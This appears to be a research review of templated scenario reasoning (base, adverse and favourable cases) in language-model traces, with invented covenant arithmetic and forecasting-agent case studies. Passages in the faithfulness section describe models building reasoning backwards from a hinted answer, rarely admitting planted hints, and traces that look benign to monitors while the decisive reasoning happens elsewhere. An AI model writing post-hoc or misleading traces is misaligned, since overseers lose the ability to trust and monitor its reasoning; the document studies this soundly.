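# Templated scenario analysis in model reasoning traces: when a stated base case decides the answer without support from the input

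## Scenario reasoning in model traces, and what it means for it to be grounded

Many current large language models write out some working before they answer, which researchers call the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. On forecasts and questions of risk, the trace sometimes follows a format common in business reports. The model describes a base case, which is the outcome it treats as expected, along with a worse alternative (the adverse case) and a better one (the favourable case). It then gives a reason to think the adverse case is unlikely and answers from the base case.

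A trace like this looks careful whether the model worked out what a company's accounts imply or wrote a paragraph about steady trading that would suit any company. Reading the trace often isn't enough to tell which happened, so researchers change the input or the trace and see whether the answer changes.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses C for the input, R for the trace and A for the answer. The input is everything the model receives, including the conversation so far, the task and any documents. The trace is a sequence of sentences, R₁, R₂ and so on. The answer comes after the trace, and recent reasoning models put tags around the trace to separate the two.

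*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why R would reveal something about how the model reached A. The first is necessity. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough run of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even on tasks they could do silently. Estimating one probability from a short file may well be a task the model could do silently. If so, A need not depend on the three cases written in R.

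### Scenarios in planning and finance

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) cites Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who in 1967 described a scenario as a hypothetical chain of events that directs attention to causes and decision points. This early planning sense of the word is quite different from a base case with a margin on either side. Scenario planning became prominent at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Shell's planners wrote several futures, ranging from one in which producer states restricted the oil supply to one in which no crisis came and growth continued. When the 1973 embargo began, Shell's leadership had already thought through a disruption of this kind.

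Planners in this tradition judge a scenario by whether it is plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and whether it challenges what the organisation already expects. They also require the scenarios in a set to differ in structure, not merely as variations on one base case, a criterion Abdelwahed and colleagues take from Ian Wilson (1998). In a simplified version of the Shell exercise, it is uncertain whether the oil cartel will hold together and whether the region will go to war. In the disruption story, war breaks out, the importing country resupplies its ally, and the cartel responds with an embargo. In the continuity story, the cartel splits, peace holds and the economy grows. Adjusting a growth rate cannot turn one of these stories into the other. A set of forecasts with earnings up 2%, down 3% and up 6% does not meet the criterion, because the forecasts differ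 only in the growth rate.

The requirement that a scenario be challenging is even harder for a base case to meet. The software that Abdelwahed and colleagues built to generate scenarios rejects any story in which every uncertain factor turns out as conventionally expected. A language model's base case would often not count as a scenario under this rule.

The set of good, middling and bad scenarios has a separate origin. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways to design scenarios. One is by how welcome each would be, with labels such as optimistic, neutral and pessimistic. Analysts can also build scenarios around an event, such as an election result, or around levels of a quantity, such as the price of electricity. The usual advice is to use no more than three to five scenarios. Stress testing, a related method common in finance, concentrates on scenarios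 that are unlikely but would do great damage.

People disagree about whether scenarios should be given probabilities. Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that an expected value makes sense only if the scenarios together cover all the possibilities and the probabilities are accurate. Real sets of scenarios rarely meet these conditions, since the price of electricity, for example, is unlikely to follow any of the paths an analyst drew. National Grid, which publishes energy scenarios for Britain, declined to give probabilities in 2014 and described its scenarios as equally plausible.

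Economists who want to weight scenarios can do so formally. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) starts with a reference forecast from a statistical model, tilts it in a different direction for each scenario, and combines the results using weights. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) applies scenario synthesis to growth and inflation in the United States, using six scenarios whose weights sum to one. The scenario in which the economy reacts more strongly to interest rates gets a weight of 0.03. Fading optimism then appears as a shift of weight among the existing scenarios. Anyone can inspect the model behind the reference forecast before judgement is applied, whereas a language model that writes three cases in prose provides no such starting point.

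Equity analysts, who assess listed companies for investors, consider scenario analysis part of competent work. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) compared professional reports with reports from four AI research agents built on 2025 models, and concluded that the agents' reports lacked robust scenario and sensitivity analysis. The professional reports also scored low on the quality of their assumptions, which depends partly on whether a report tests them against ranges or scenarios. The professional firm averaged 1.91 out of 4, and the agents averaged between 1.45 and 2.00.

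### A covenant forecast, worked through

This example and its numbers are invented. A firm has a bank loan with a covenant, a contractual condition that its debt must stay below a certain multiple of its earnings. If the firm breaches the covenant, the bank can demand its money back. A model has the firm's recent accounts and must estimate the chance of a breach in the coming year. The accounts show that earnings have fallen for three quarters in a row and that the ratio of debt to earnings is just under the limit, which leaves almost no headroom.

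The model writes that in the base case trading stabilises and the firm stays within its covenant. It gives this case a weight of 70% and a breach chance of 5%. The adverse case, a sharp downturn, gets a weight of 10% and a breach chance of 80%. The favourable case, a recovery, gets 20% and no chance of breach. The answer is the sum of each weight times its breach chance:

0.70 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.115, or 11.5%.

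Here is that calculation beside two altered ones.

| Version | Base case | Adverse case | Favourable case | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 70% × 5% | 10% × 80% | 20% × 0% | 11.5% |
| Base case taken from the file | 70% × 50% | 10% × 80% | 20% × 0% | 43% |
| Ten points of weight moved from favourable to adverse | 70% × 5% | 20% × 80% | 10% × 0% | 19.5% |

A sceptical reader will probably question the weights, because the model seems to have played down the risk by giving the adverse case a small weight. Doubling that weight gives only 19.5%, and moving all of the favourable case's weight to the adverse case gives 27.5%. To reach 43% by taking weight from the base case, the reader would have to move 42 points, leaving the adverse case at 52% and the base case at 28%. The adverse case would then be the expected outcome, and the "base case" label would be on the wrong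 paragraph.

Moving one percentage point of weight from the favourable case to the adverse case adds 0.8 points to the answer, slightly more than the 0.7 points added by raising the base case's breach chance by one point. But the base case's breach chance decides the answer, because it is set at 5% when the accounts suggest something like 50%, and the base case's 70% weight carries most of that error into the answer.

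The three cases also fail Wilson's criterion. In them, trading holds, slips or picks up, all relative to a stable level that does not appear in the file. None of them covers the most ordinary reading of the accounts, which is that earnings keep falling as they have and the firm runs out of headroom without any shock.

### Two links, four combinations

Two links connect the input to the answer, one from the input to the base case and one from the base case to the answer. The first holds if the base case is grounded, meaning that the model drew it from evidence in the input, so it changes when relevant evidence changes. A base case that would be much the same whatever the input contained is boilerplate. The second link holds if the base case is load-bearing, meaning that changing it changes the answer; otherwise, the base case is decorative.

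When the base case is grounded and decides the answer, the model reasons the way the trace suggests. It reads that earnings are falling, sets the chance of a breach at 50% and arrives at 43%. If the accounts showed rising earnings, it would write a different base case and reach a different number.

A base case can be grounded in the input and still have no effect on the answer. The model might write an accurate paragraph about the three bad quarters, then return the same number it would have returned without it, perhaps because it associates the firm's industry with safe borrowers. Checking the paragraph against the accounts would not reveal this. Only editing the paragraph and finding that the number stays the same would.

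Boilerplate may not harm the forecast if it is also decorative. The model could account for the thin headroom without writing about it, and answer 43% after a stock paragraph about stable trading. The trace would then be worthless as an explanation, but the bank could still use the number.

In the worked example, the answer depends on a boilerplate sentence. Once the model has written "trading stabilises, 5%", everything it writes next is based partly on that text, and the multiplication uses 5% wherever the figure came from. Changing the 5% to 50% would raise the answer from 11.5% to 43%. If the file described a thriving firm instead, the model would write the same sentence and the answer would still be 11.5%, so the bank has an estimate for borrowers in general rather than for the borrower it asked about.

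Evidence can affect the answer without going through the base case. It can do so through the weights, through the adverse case, or without being stated in the trace. If a researcher deletes the earnings figures and the answer changes, the base case may still be boilerplate, so the researcher also has to check whether the base case changed.

Agreement with the file is not enough for grounding either, because a stock paragraph about steady trading is accurate whenever the firm is steady. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter check. The model writes its trace as separate claims, each with pointers to the supporting passages and, optionally, a stated confidence. A separate verifier estimates the probability that the claim follows from the full text, then estimates it again with the cited passages blanked out. The method then measures the distance from the blanked-out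 probability to the model's stated confidence, and from the blanked-out probability to the full-text probability. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the distance to the full-text probability is shorter, the evidence does not justify the confidence.

In another invented example, suppose the model is 95% confident that trading has stabilised, and the verifier gives this claim a probability of 50% with the passages hidden and 60% with them visible. The model's confidence requires about 0.71 bits of evidence, but the passages supply only about 0.03, so the base case fails the check by a wide margin. Passing the check would not show that the model had used the passages, because the check measures only whether they support the claim.

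### Faithfulness and its conditions

A trace is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides this into four conditions. Its running example is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

Causal relevance means that the individual steps affect the answer. If negating a step leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant. Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the reasoning. If a prompt falsely hints that the three sides of a triangle add up to 32 cm, a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The geometry above that step is then correct but did not produce the answer. Completeness requires the trace to disclose every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal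 computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits. Soundness requires the reasoning to meet the standards of logic or of the field. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary but sensibly relax soundness, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning correctly.

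None of the four conditions is the same as grounding. In the covenant example, negating the boilerplate base case changes the answer, so the base case is causally relevant. The 11.5% comes from the three cases, so causal dependence holds. The trace leaves out the falling earnings, but they had no influence on the answer, so it is hard to call the trace incomplete. Only soundness fails, because a competent credit analyst would have used the accounts, and Barez and colleagues do not insist on soundness. The trace faithfully reports a forecast that ignored the evidence, so testing only for faithfulness will not catch the problem.

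Post-hoc reasoning is a different failure, in which the model has in effect settled its answer before it writes the reasoning that justifies it. Barez and colleagues recount a case from work by Lindsey and colleagues in which a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation ending at 4, but analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. In related experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, although other researchers have cautioned that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

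A model can easily build a weighted forecast backwards from its answer. If it has already reached "low risk", it can choose 70%, 5% and 10% so that the sum comes out low, and the arithmetic will be correct. Such a trace need not be boilerplate, because it can be full of details from the file that the model selected to fit the answer.

Monitors, the automated systems that read a model's trace and flag suspicious behaviour, can only be as reliable as the trace. Korbak and colleagues warn that a trace can look benign while the reasoning that matters happens elsewhere in the model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats missing information as the most acute monitoring failure, because a trace that adds nothing to the prompt cannot help anyone predict what the model will do.

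### Evidence on the three-case form itself

No study appears to have measured how often models write the base, adverse and favourable form, how often its base case is boilerplate, or how often the answer depends on it.

Several studies are closely related. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes instructions to analyse hypothetical scenarios among the prompts it tests, and Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, collected full traces from agents on 1,417 forecasting questions. *OptimismBench* (2026) measures something close to playing down the adverse case. It gives 16 models 60 short situations in paired wordings, such as the chance that a student passes an exam and the chance that the student does not. The two answers should add up to 100%, and the benchmark uses departures from that total to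 detect a lean towards good or bad outcomes. This method does not require knowing what happened, but it also does not inspect a base case, so a lean towards optimism could come from anywhere in the model's processing.

The closest thing to a real example comes from Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), *Is Capability a Liability?*, who studied forecasts of series that grow ever faster and may then break, such as epidemics and runaway inflation. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices from the hyperinflation of 1985 to 1989, wrote: "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty. But following the trend..." It set the alternative aside in half a sentence and answered from the expected path, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

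Unlike in the covenant example, the expected path here looks grounded because the trend was in the data, but the forecast was still absurd. Grounding concerns where a base case comes from, so a grounded base case can still be wrong. Models correctly identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions, so ignorance did not cause the error. Merrill and colleagues also added a stock caution to the prompt, "the current trend may or may not continue", but it did not help much, and the more capable models still made the worse forecasts of hyperinflation and of COVID-19 cases.

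Their results also suggest caution about how to score answers. In forecasts of a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. But at the longest horizon they did worse on matched questions that asked for a whole range of values and were scored across every possible threshold. A coarse answer can hide a bad base case. In the covenant example, a bank that asked only whether a breach was more likely than not would get "no" at both 11.5% and 43%, and an experimenter who saw only those two answers would wrongly class the base case as decorative.

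The Brazilian forecast is a single quoted response. Nobody reports deleting its clause about currency reform or rewriting the one about the trend, so it is unknown whether either clause affected the numbers. Studies have made such changes to other kinds of traces. Some concern forecasting agents that fixed on an extreme outcome and dismissed milder ones, some concern template collapse, in which reasoning stops varying with the input, and some change a single step to see whether the answer changes too. These studies are only indirect evidence about the three-case form, because applying them to a stated base case requires inferring from one kind of trace to another.

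## Forecasting agents that judged the extreme outcome and dismissed the milder ones

A forecasting agent is a language model that searches for and reads web pages before it gives a probability. FutureSearch, a company that builds such agents, had expert human forecasters read some of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts. In several cases the agent had described a dramatic event, explained at length why it was unlikely, and then given the whole question a low probability, even though a much smaller event would have been enough for the answer to be yes.

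The forecasts come from a benchmark called Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), which has 1,417 yes-or-no questions about the last months of 2025. Liptay and colleagues stored roughly 10,000 web pages for each question. The agents could search only these stored pages, so they could not look up what had happened, and the researchers could rerun an agent on the same material. Most of the questions concern politics, regulation and economics. FutureSearch reports that 27.3% of all the questions resolved yes.

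### How the reviewers chose the forecasts

Liptay and colleagues asked each agent to do research and give a brief rationale and a probability, with no advice on how to forecast. Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of the four agents, with a Brier score of 0.130. They also built a stronger reference forecaster, which scored 0.119. If an event has a true chance q, forecasting p instead of q raises the expected Brier score by (p − q)². Being 10 percentage points off on every question therefore adds 0.10² = 0.01 to the expected score, about the gap between these two forecasters.

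The reference forecaster was there to limit hindsight bias. Events forecast at 15% should happen about 15% of the time, even though the forecast looks foolish in hindsight when one does. The reference forecaster also had no access to the outcomes, so if it gave a much better number, a better number was probably available in advance.

The experts reviewed 130 forecasts, including roughly the 5% with the worst scores and roughly the 5% that trailed the reference forecaster by the most. They judged most of the 130 to be good and found significant reasoning errors in 24. Liptay and colleagues ran the agent again and kept a case only if both runs made the same error. Hindsight could still have affected the results, because both 5% groups were selected by score, and scores depend on the outcome.

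The reference forecaster is also an imperfect standard for comparison. Its methods include averaging several runs, adjusting for past miscalibration, and correcting biases in the written rationales. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy may partly reflect overfitting to these questions, and FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) gives the same warning about any benchmark that a team uses during development.

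Some of the 24 errors concerned people. The agent misjudged whether political and business leaders would do what they had announced, or missed why they would want to. The other errors were specific to forecasting, and Liptay and colleagues describe three:

- The agent considers the most extreme version of an outcome, shows that it is unlikely, and marks down the milder versions with it.
- The agent follows a base rate (how often something has happened before) too strictly after the process behind it has been disrupted.
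- The agent produces a good forecast and then retreats to a more conservative prior, meaning the estimate it might have started from.

They do not report how many of the 24 errors were of each kind.

### Venezuela, Iran, and Israel and Lebanon

FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* gives examples of agents judging only the extreme version of an event. In mid-October 2025, an agent had to forecast whether the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of the year. It answered 15%, citing Venezuela's Russian-supplied air defences, the war powers of Congress, opposition from Colombia and other neighbours, and analysts who thought the American force too small for a full-scale invasion. Most of these reasons concern a major attack, but a single drone strike on an undefended target would also have counted. The CIA carried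 one out on 24 December. The Intercept (2025) reported that it hit a dock that American officials linked to a Venezuelan gang, and that nobody was there.

The agent did consider a covert CIA operation but assumed that it would not involve an air strike. A similar question on a public forecasting site, *When will the US publicly acknowledge that it executed a military strike* (sai_39, 2025), excluded CIA operations, so the same dock strike would not have counted under its wording.

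FutureSearch calls the agent's reasons against a major attack correct. But on 3 January 2026, three days after the question's window closed, *Trump captures Maduro after 'large-scale strike' on Venezuela* (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026) reported that the extreme outcome had happened too. This doesn't prove that a major attack was likely in October, but the agent may have underrated both the extreme and the milder outcomes. That makes this a poor example of an agent that rightly dismissed the extreme and forgot the rest.

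On the Iran question, the agent gave a 7% chance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect at least one Iranian facility other than the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter of 2025. It cited the Iranian parliament's suspension of cooperation in June, Iran's exit from the 2015 nuclear deal on 18 October, and the collapse of an inspection agreement two days later. It concluded that diplomacy was moving "clearly away from cooperation". That evidence mostly concerns the bombed enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, where the main dispute lay, but a routine visit to any of about thirteen undamaged facilities would have counted as an inspection.

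Inspectors had been visiting some of those facilities since late August. Iran's foreign ministry confirmed the visits on 10 November, and two days later the IAEA documented seven inspections at four facilities. FutureSearch does not say whether the agent's research had found any sign of the visits. If it had not, missing evidence contributed to the 7% forecast, along with the badly chosen scenario.

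The lowest of the three forecasts, 3%, was for a public announcement by Israel and Lebanon that direct bilateral negotiations had begun. The agent treated the question as one about formal peace talks and cited the lack of diplomatic relations, opposition from the armed group Hezbollah, and the failure of an American initiative on 20 October. The question was settled as "yes" because of a meeting at the United Nations peacekeeping headquarters in Naqoura, chaired by an American and attended by civilian representatives whom both governments had publicly appointed. The agent had cited an article about American pressure for such talks, but dismissed the idea because one attempt had stalled. A stricter judge might have ruled that a meeting under an American chair was not bilateral, so part of this miss may be due to how the question was settled.

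In all three cases, the agent required a much more extreme outcome for "yes" than the question did. "Catastrophizing" is a slightly odd name for this, because a person who catastrophizes expects the worst, whereas the agent thought the extreme outcome was improbable. In two of the cases, that outcome was also good news, with nuclear cooperation restored in one and a peace process in the other.

### The arithmetic of a range of outcomes

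Suppose there is a 5% chance of a large strike and a 20% chance of only a small strike. These outcomes cannot both occur, so the chance of at least one strike is 5% + 20% = 25%. An agent that considers only the large strike answers 5%. If the 20% also included small strikes that led to large ones, the total would be lower than 25%, but not below 20%.

The error is hard to notice from scores, as the Brier scores for the two answers show.

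| Forecast | Score if a strike happens | Score if none happens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

The 25% forecast scores better on average, by 0.04. But three times out of four there is no strike, and the mistaken forecast scores better. Anyone who reviews only badly scored forecasts will therefore miss most of these mistakes. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their review left out forecasts that were right for the wrong reason.

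In the three-case form, the mistaken forecast has a base case of no major attack, weighted 95%, and an adverse case of a large strike, weighted 5%. Small strikes fall inside the base case, where the agent gives them no chance. It should give them about a 21% chance there, which makes their overall probability about 20% (0.95 × 0.21 ≈ 0.20). As in the covenant example, the mistake is in the base case, not in the weight of the adverse case.

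FutureSearch advises people who use Claude for planning to state the range of outcomes they have in mind. That seems sensible, though FutureSearch does not report testing whether it helps.

### Base rates that had expired

The agent's tendency to rely on past patterns led to a case closer to the template. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes the agent forecasting whether the Council of the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and the end of 2025. The Council had amended them in February, April, July and September. Nobody had asked the agent for a base rate, but it used these amendments as one and answered 95% in both runs. The next amendment came in March 2026.

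The September package was a comprehensive overhaul timed to a legal deadline in October, and it left the Council little reason to act again that year. The agent knew about the package and wrote that it might reduce the need for further action. It then described the only route to a "no" as "an unusual multi-month pause on these instruments, which contradicts established patterns". The trace therefore has an expected path, one alternative, and a circular reason for dismissing that alternative. The agent used the past pattern as evidence against the possibility that the pattern had ended.

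A base rate can also come from a very short history. The Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in five days when the agent gave an 85% chance that it would be down at least 8% by the end of the year. The agent noted that an election was six days away and that the incumbent was leading, which usually strengthens a currency, but it extrapolated the fall. The peso rose about 10% the day after the vote and ended the year about 5% down.

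FutureSearch describes four cases of a different failure, in which the agent retreated from a good forecast. In each, the analysis looks grounded, because the agent derived the right answer, wrote out the calculation, and cited the right precedent, but the agent then gave a probability that did not follow from it.

A mismatch of this kind can also occur without the model changing its mind. FutureSearch's later work on its forecasts, *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, found eight cases in which a reviewing model reached one number in its reasoning and recorded another, nearly always just the first digit of the intended number.

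### A strike that the agent expected

In the Nigerian case, the agent expected the dramatic outcome. The question was whether the Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a new nationwide strike, lasting at least seven days, between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A two-week warning strike was already under way but did not count because it had begun on 13 October. The agent gave a qualifying strike a 72% probability in one run and 75% in the other. The reference forecaster gave 30%, and no qualifying strike took place.

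Liptay and colleagues print the full trace of the 72% run, so readers can follow how the agent used one piece of evidence. Partway through, the agent noted that the union would meet again after the two weeks and take further action if the government had not met its demands. It also recorded the union president's statement that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". In its final analysis, the agent repeated the threat but left out that it depended on the government not meeting the union's demands.

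The agent's final analysis followed a familiar pattern. It described the most likely route to a strike, then listed evidence for and against it. The evidence against was substantial: progress on five of the union's seven demands, mediation by the Senate, and earlier warning strikes that had ended in concessions. The agent dismissed this evidence because the underlying grievances were old and the window was long. It never considered two points that the reference forecaster used: the union usually gives the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike, and universities close for Christmas. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government on 23 December.

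The dropped hedge is slightly weaker evidence than Liptay and colleagues suggest. They quote the president as saying that the union would meet "to decide when to begin" an indefinite strike, which leaves the timing more clearly open than whether to strike at all. The final analysis also mentioned that the union's executive council was meeting to evaluate the strike, but the agent wrote as though the outcome were already known.

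### Asking how the forecast could be wrong

Liptay and colleagues also looked for general differences between the agents' rationales and the reference forecaster's. They took ten habits that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others associate with accurate human forecasting, and had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rank them by prominence in each rationale. Asking in advance why the forecast might turn out wrong ranked among the top three habits in 37.8% of the reference forecaster's rationales and in 9.5% of Opus 4.6's.

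The ranking somewhat exaggerates this difference because each rationale has only three top places. Searching for information took one of them in 94.3% of Opus 4.6's rationales and 38.0% of the reference forecaster's. Excluding searches, asking how the forecast could be wrong takes about 14% of the reference forecaster's remaining places and about 5% of Opus 4.6's. The ratio is then about three to one instead of four to one, which is still large.

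Format is a more serious problem. The researchers designed a structure for the reference forecaster's rationales but let the agents write as they liked, and they acknowledge that this probably influenced the ranks. A model that has to include a section on how it could be wrong will write one, but the content may be boilerplate.

The better Brier score also does not show that the habit helps. Averaging the forecasts of the four ordinary agents, without changing how any of them reasoned, gave a score of 0.125, which is nearly half of the improvement from 0.130 to 0.119.

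### What reading the traces can establish

The agent's reasoning in these cases was not simply boilerplate, since it contained dates, names, legal steps and recent statements that would make no sense in an answer to another question. The fault lay in how the agent built its scenarios. It drew on the news but neglected the question's wording, such as "at least one" strike or "any" facility, which was also part of the input.

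The agent could still have settled on its Venezuela forecast before producing the reasoning for it. It could also have thought about small strikes and allowed for them in its 15%, which would be rather high for an invasion alone. The trace is not enough to tell whether either happened. Nobody reports removing the air defences from the agent's evidence, as researchers have done with evidence in a test of another forecaster, or asking the agent for separate probabilities of a large strike and a small one.

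The closest case to such a test is an accidental one, a question about whether Brazil's lower house of Congress would pass a recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025. The agent's first run missed the most important piece of evidence, that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a strong reason to want the bill passed. That run forecast 30%. The second run found this evidence and forecast 35%. The reference forecaster treated the summit as a major catalyst and gave 70%, and the bill passed. The five-point difference between the runs is smaller than the standard deviation of about eight points in the agent's repeated forecasts on a set of 200 difficult questions, where nothing was deliberately changed. The summit may have had no effect on the agent's answer, but two runs that also differed in their other searches are not enough to tell.

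It is also unknown how common these errors are, because the experts read under a tenth of the forecasts and chose them for being bad. FutureSearch's account of the Venezuelan, Iranian and Israeli-Lebanese cases does not give the reference forecaster's numbers, so readers cannot check that a better forecast was available. The three cases had little effect on Opus 4.6's overall score, since perfect foresight on all of them would have improved its average by less than 0.002.

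### Newer models

Researchers cannot simply repeat the study on later models, because Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of events that happened after the questions were written. FutureSearch has built a third benchmark, BTF-3, with questions from 2026. On the yes-or-no questions, it reports Brier scores of 0.116 for Claude Opus 5, 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.137 for GPT-6 Astra at a low effort setting. These scores cannot be compared with the 0.130 for Opus 4.6 because the questions are different. The published results also do not include an expert review of reasoning errors.

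The nearest thing to a follow-up checks whether an agent's forecasts make sense together. FutureSearch gives the example of an agent that puts the chance of Russia invading any European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. This breaks no rule of probability, but it leaves only a 1% chance that Russia invades another of these countries without also invading Austria. An agent would make the same kind of mistake if it gave 5% both to a large strike on Venezuela and to any strike at all, because that leaves no chance of there being only smaller strikes.

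FutureSearch had a model look for such tensions in the forecasts of nine agents on 1,430 questions and repair them. The repairs moved the forecasts of Opus 5, the most accurate agent, by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, and those of Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate, by 2.04. All nine agents scored better after the repairs, four of them by a statistically significant margin. Newer models evidently still give broad and narrow forecasts that are hard to reconcile, though FutureSearch does not say how many of the repairs involved an agent judging an extreme outcome in place of a milder one. The check also needs several related questions, so it cannot catch an agent that answers a single question about "any strike" as though it were about an invasion.

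## Prompts and training that produce scenario-style reasoning

Liptay and colleagues gave their forecasting agents no advice on how to forecast, so they did not tell the agents to compare possible outcomes. Developers of other forecasting bots do ask for this comparison, sometimes line by line. A model can also learn a fixed way of reasoning without instruction, if developers train it on questions with known outcomes and the traces that lead to good forecasts share a layout.

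### A prompt that asks for a status quo and two scenarios

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for bots and enters some of its own. In spring 2026 it compared 65 of these bots, which ran on different models but shared a prompt that has changed little since 2024. For a yes-or-no question, the prompt supplies the background, the resolution criteria and a summary of recent news. The model must then write four things before it answers:

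- the time left until the outcome is known
- the outcome if nothing changed
- a brief scenario that ends in No
- a brief scenario that ends in Yes

The prompt adds that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. Metaculus uses the same wording in its template bot.

This is close to the three-case form, with the status quo as the base case, although the Yes and No scenarios don't have to be good and bad outcomes. A bot that follows the prompt will write opposing scenarios for every question, regardless of what the news contains.

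The request for a status quo outcome is also ambiguous. In the covenant example, "if nothing changed" could mean that the firm stays within its covenant or that its earnings keep falling until it breaches. A model can give the first answer for any firm that has not yet breached, without reading its accounts.

Other developers give similar advice. A prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses almost the same words to recommend base rates and extra weight on the status quo. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which provides environments for training and testing forecasting agents, tells the agent to start from a base rate so that a vivid story does not dominate, and not to invent specifics. The second instruction is at least relevant to where the content comes from.

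### What these prompts do to accuracy

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. They used four models from 2024 and 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024. One prompt, Base Rate First, asks how often similar events have happened and tells the model to adjust from there. Hypothetical Scenario Analysis asks the model to imagine scenarios in which the event does and does not occur. Premortem asks for the chain of events that would lead to a definite yes and the chain that would lead to a definite no.

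With 37 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance, so the researchers adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. The table gives the change in Brier score from the plain request. Negative changes are improvements, and adjusted p-values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Adjusted p | Simpler test | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | 0.77 | −0.016 | 0.036 |
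| Hypothetical Scenario Analysis | −0.007 | 0.77 | −0.012 | 0.11 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 0.77 | −0.013 | 0.089 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | <0.001 | +0.025 | 0.036 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +0.033 | <0.001 | +0.028 | 0.010 |

In the main analysis, no prompt significantly improved the forecasts, and two made them worse. These were Bayesian Reasoning, which tells the model to start from a prior and update it with each new piece of information, and Propose-Evaluate-Select, which tells it to write five candidate answers and choose the best. The simpler test favours Base Rate First and two other prompts, but it is less reliable because it treats roughly 390 forecasts as independent when they concern only 100 questions. The main analysis accounts for this overlap.

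A second study tested 18 longer prompts on six models, including the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and again none helped significantly. Combining the scenario and premortem prompts changed the score by +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Expert human forecasters wrote a prompt that has the model give odds under several conditions, and it made the score worse by 0.023.

These results are of little use for judging scenarios drawn from evidence. The prompts contained the question but no news, so a model had to fill its scenarios from memory. The premortem also had the model imagine looking back from a year ahead, although the questions were due to resolve within weeks.

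Benjamin Wilson tested the status-quo prompt in Metaculus' *analysis of automated prompt engineering for forecasting*. His software generated and recombined prompts, then tried the best on 230 questions with news summaries. He scored each forecast by its agreement with the Metaculus crowd, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and matching the crowd earns 38.8. The best replacement prompt raised GPT-4.1-nano's score from −6.4 to 11.7 and GPT-4.1's from 15.0 to 21.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.3 with the status-quo prompt and at most 18.1 with the replacements. But the best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on arguing both sides, so the test did not compare prompts with and without scenarios. Nobody seems to have tested the Metaculus prompt with only the scenario lines removed.

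### A forecaster trained on resolved questions

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, trained a model without telling it to use base rates. Each question concerns a monthly index of supply disruption for one country or product. The model sees recent index values and news articles, and estimates the chance that the index will rise next month by more than one standard deviation of its past monthly changes. The prompt asks only for a probability and a brief explanation grounded in the news.

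The researchers started from the open model GPT-OSS-120B and trained it on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025. In this kind of training, the model writes several traces for each question. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which introduced the method, used four. Each trace's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 30% scores ln 0.30 = −1.20 if a shock occurs and ln 0.70 = −0.36 if none does. Training then makes the traces that score above the group's average more likely. The reward depends only on the forecast probability, but the update applies to the whole trace, so phrases and layouts that tend to come before good forecasts can also become more common.

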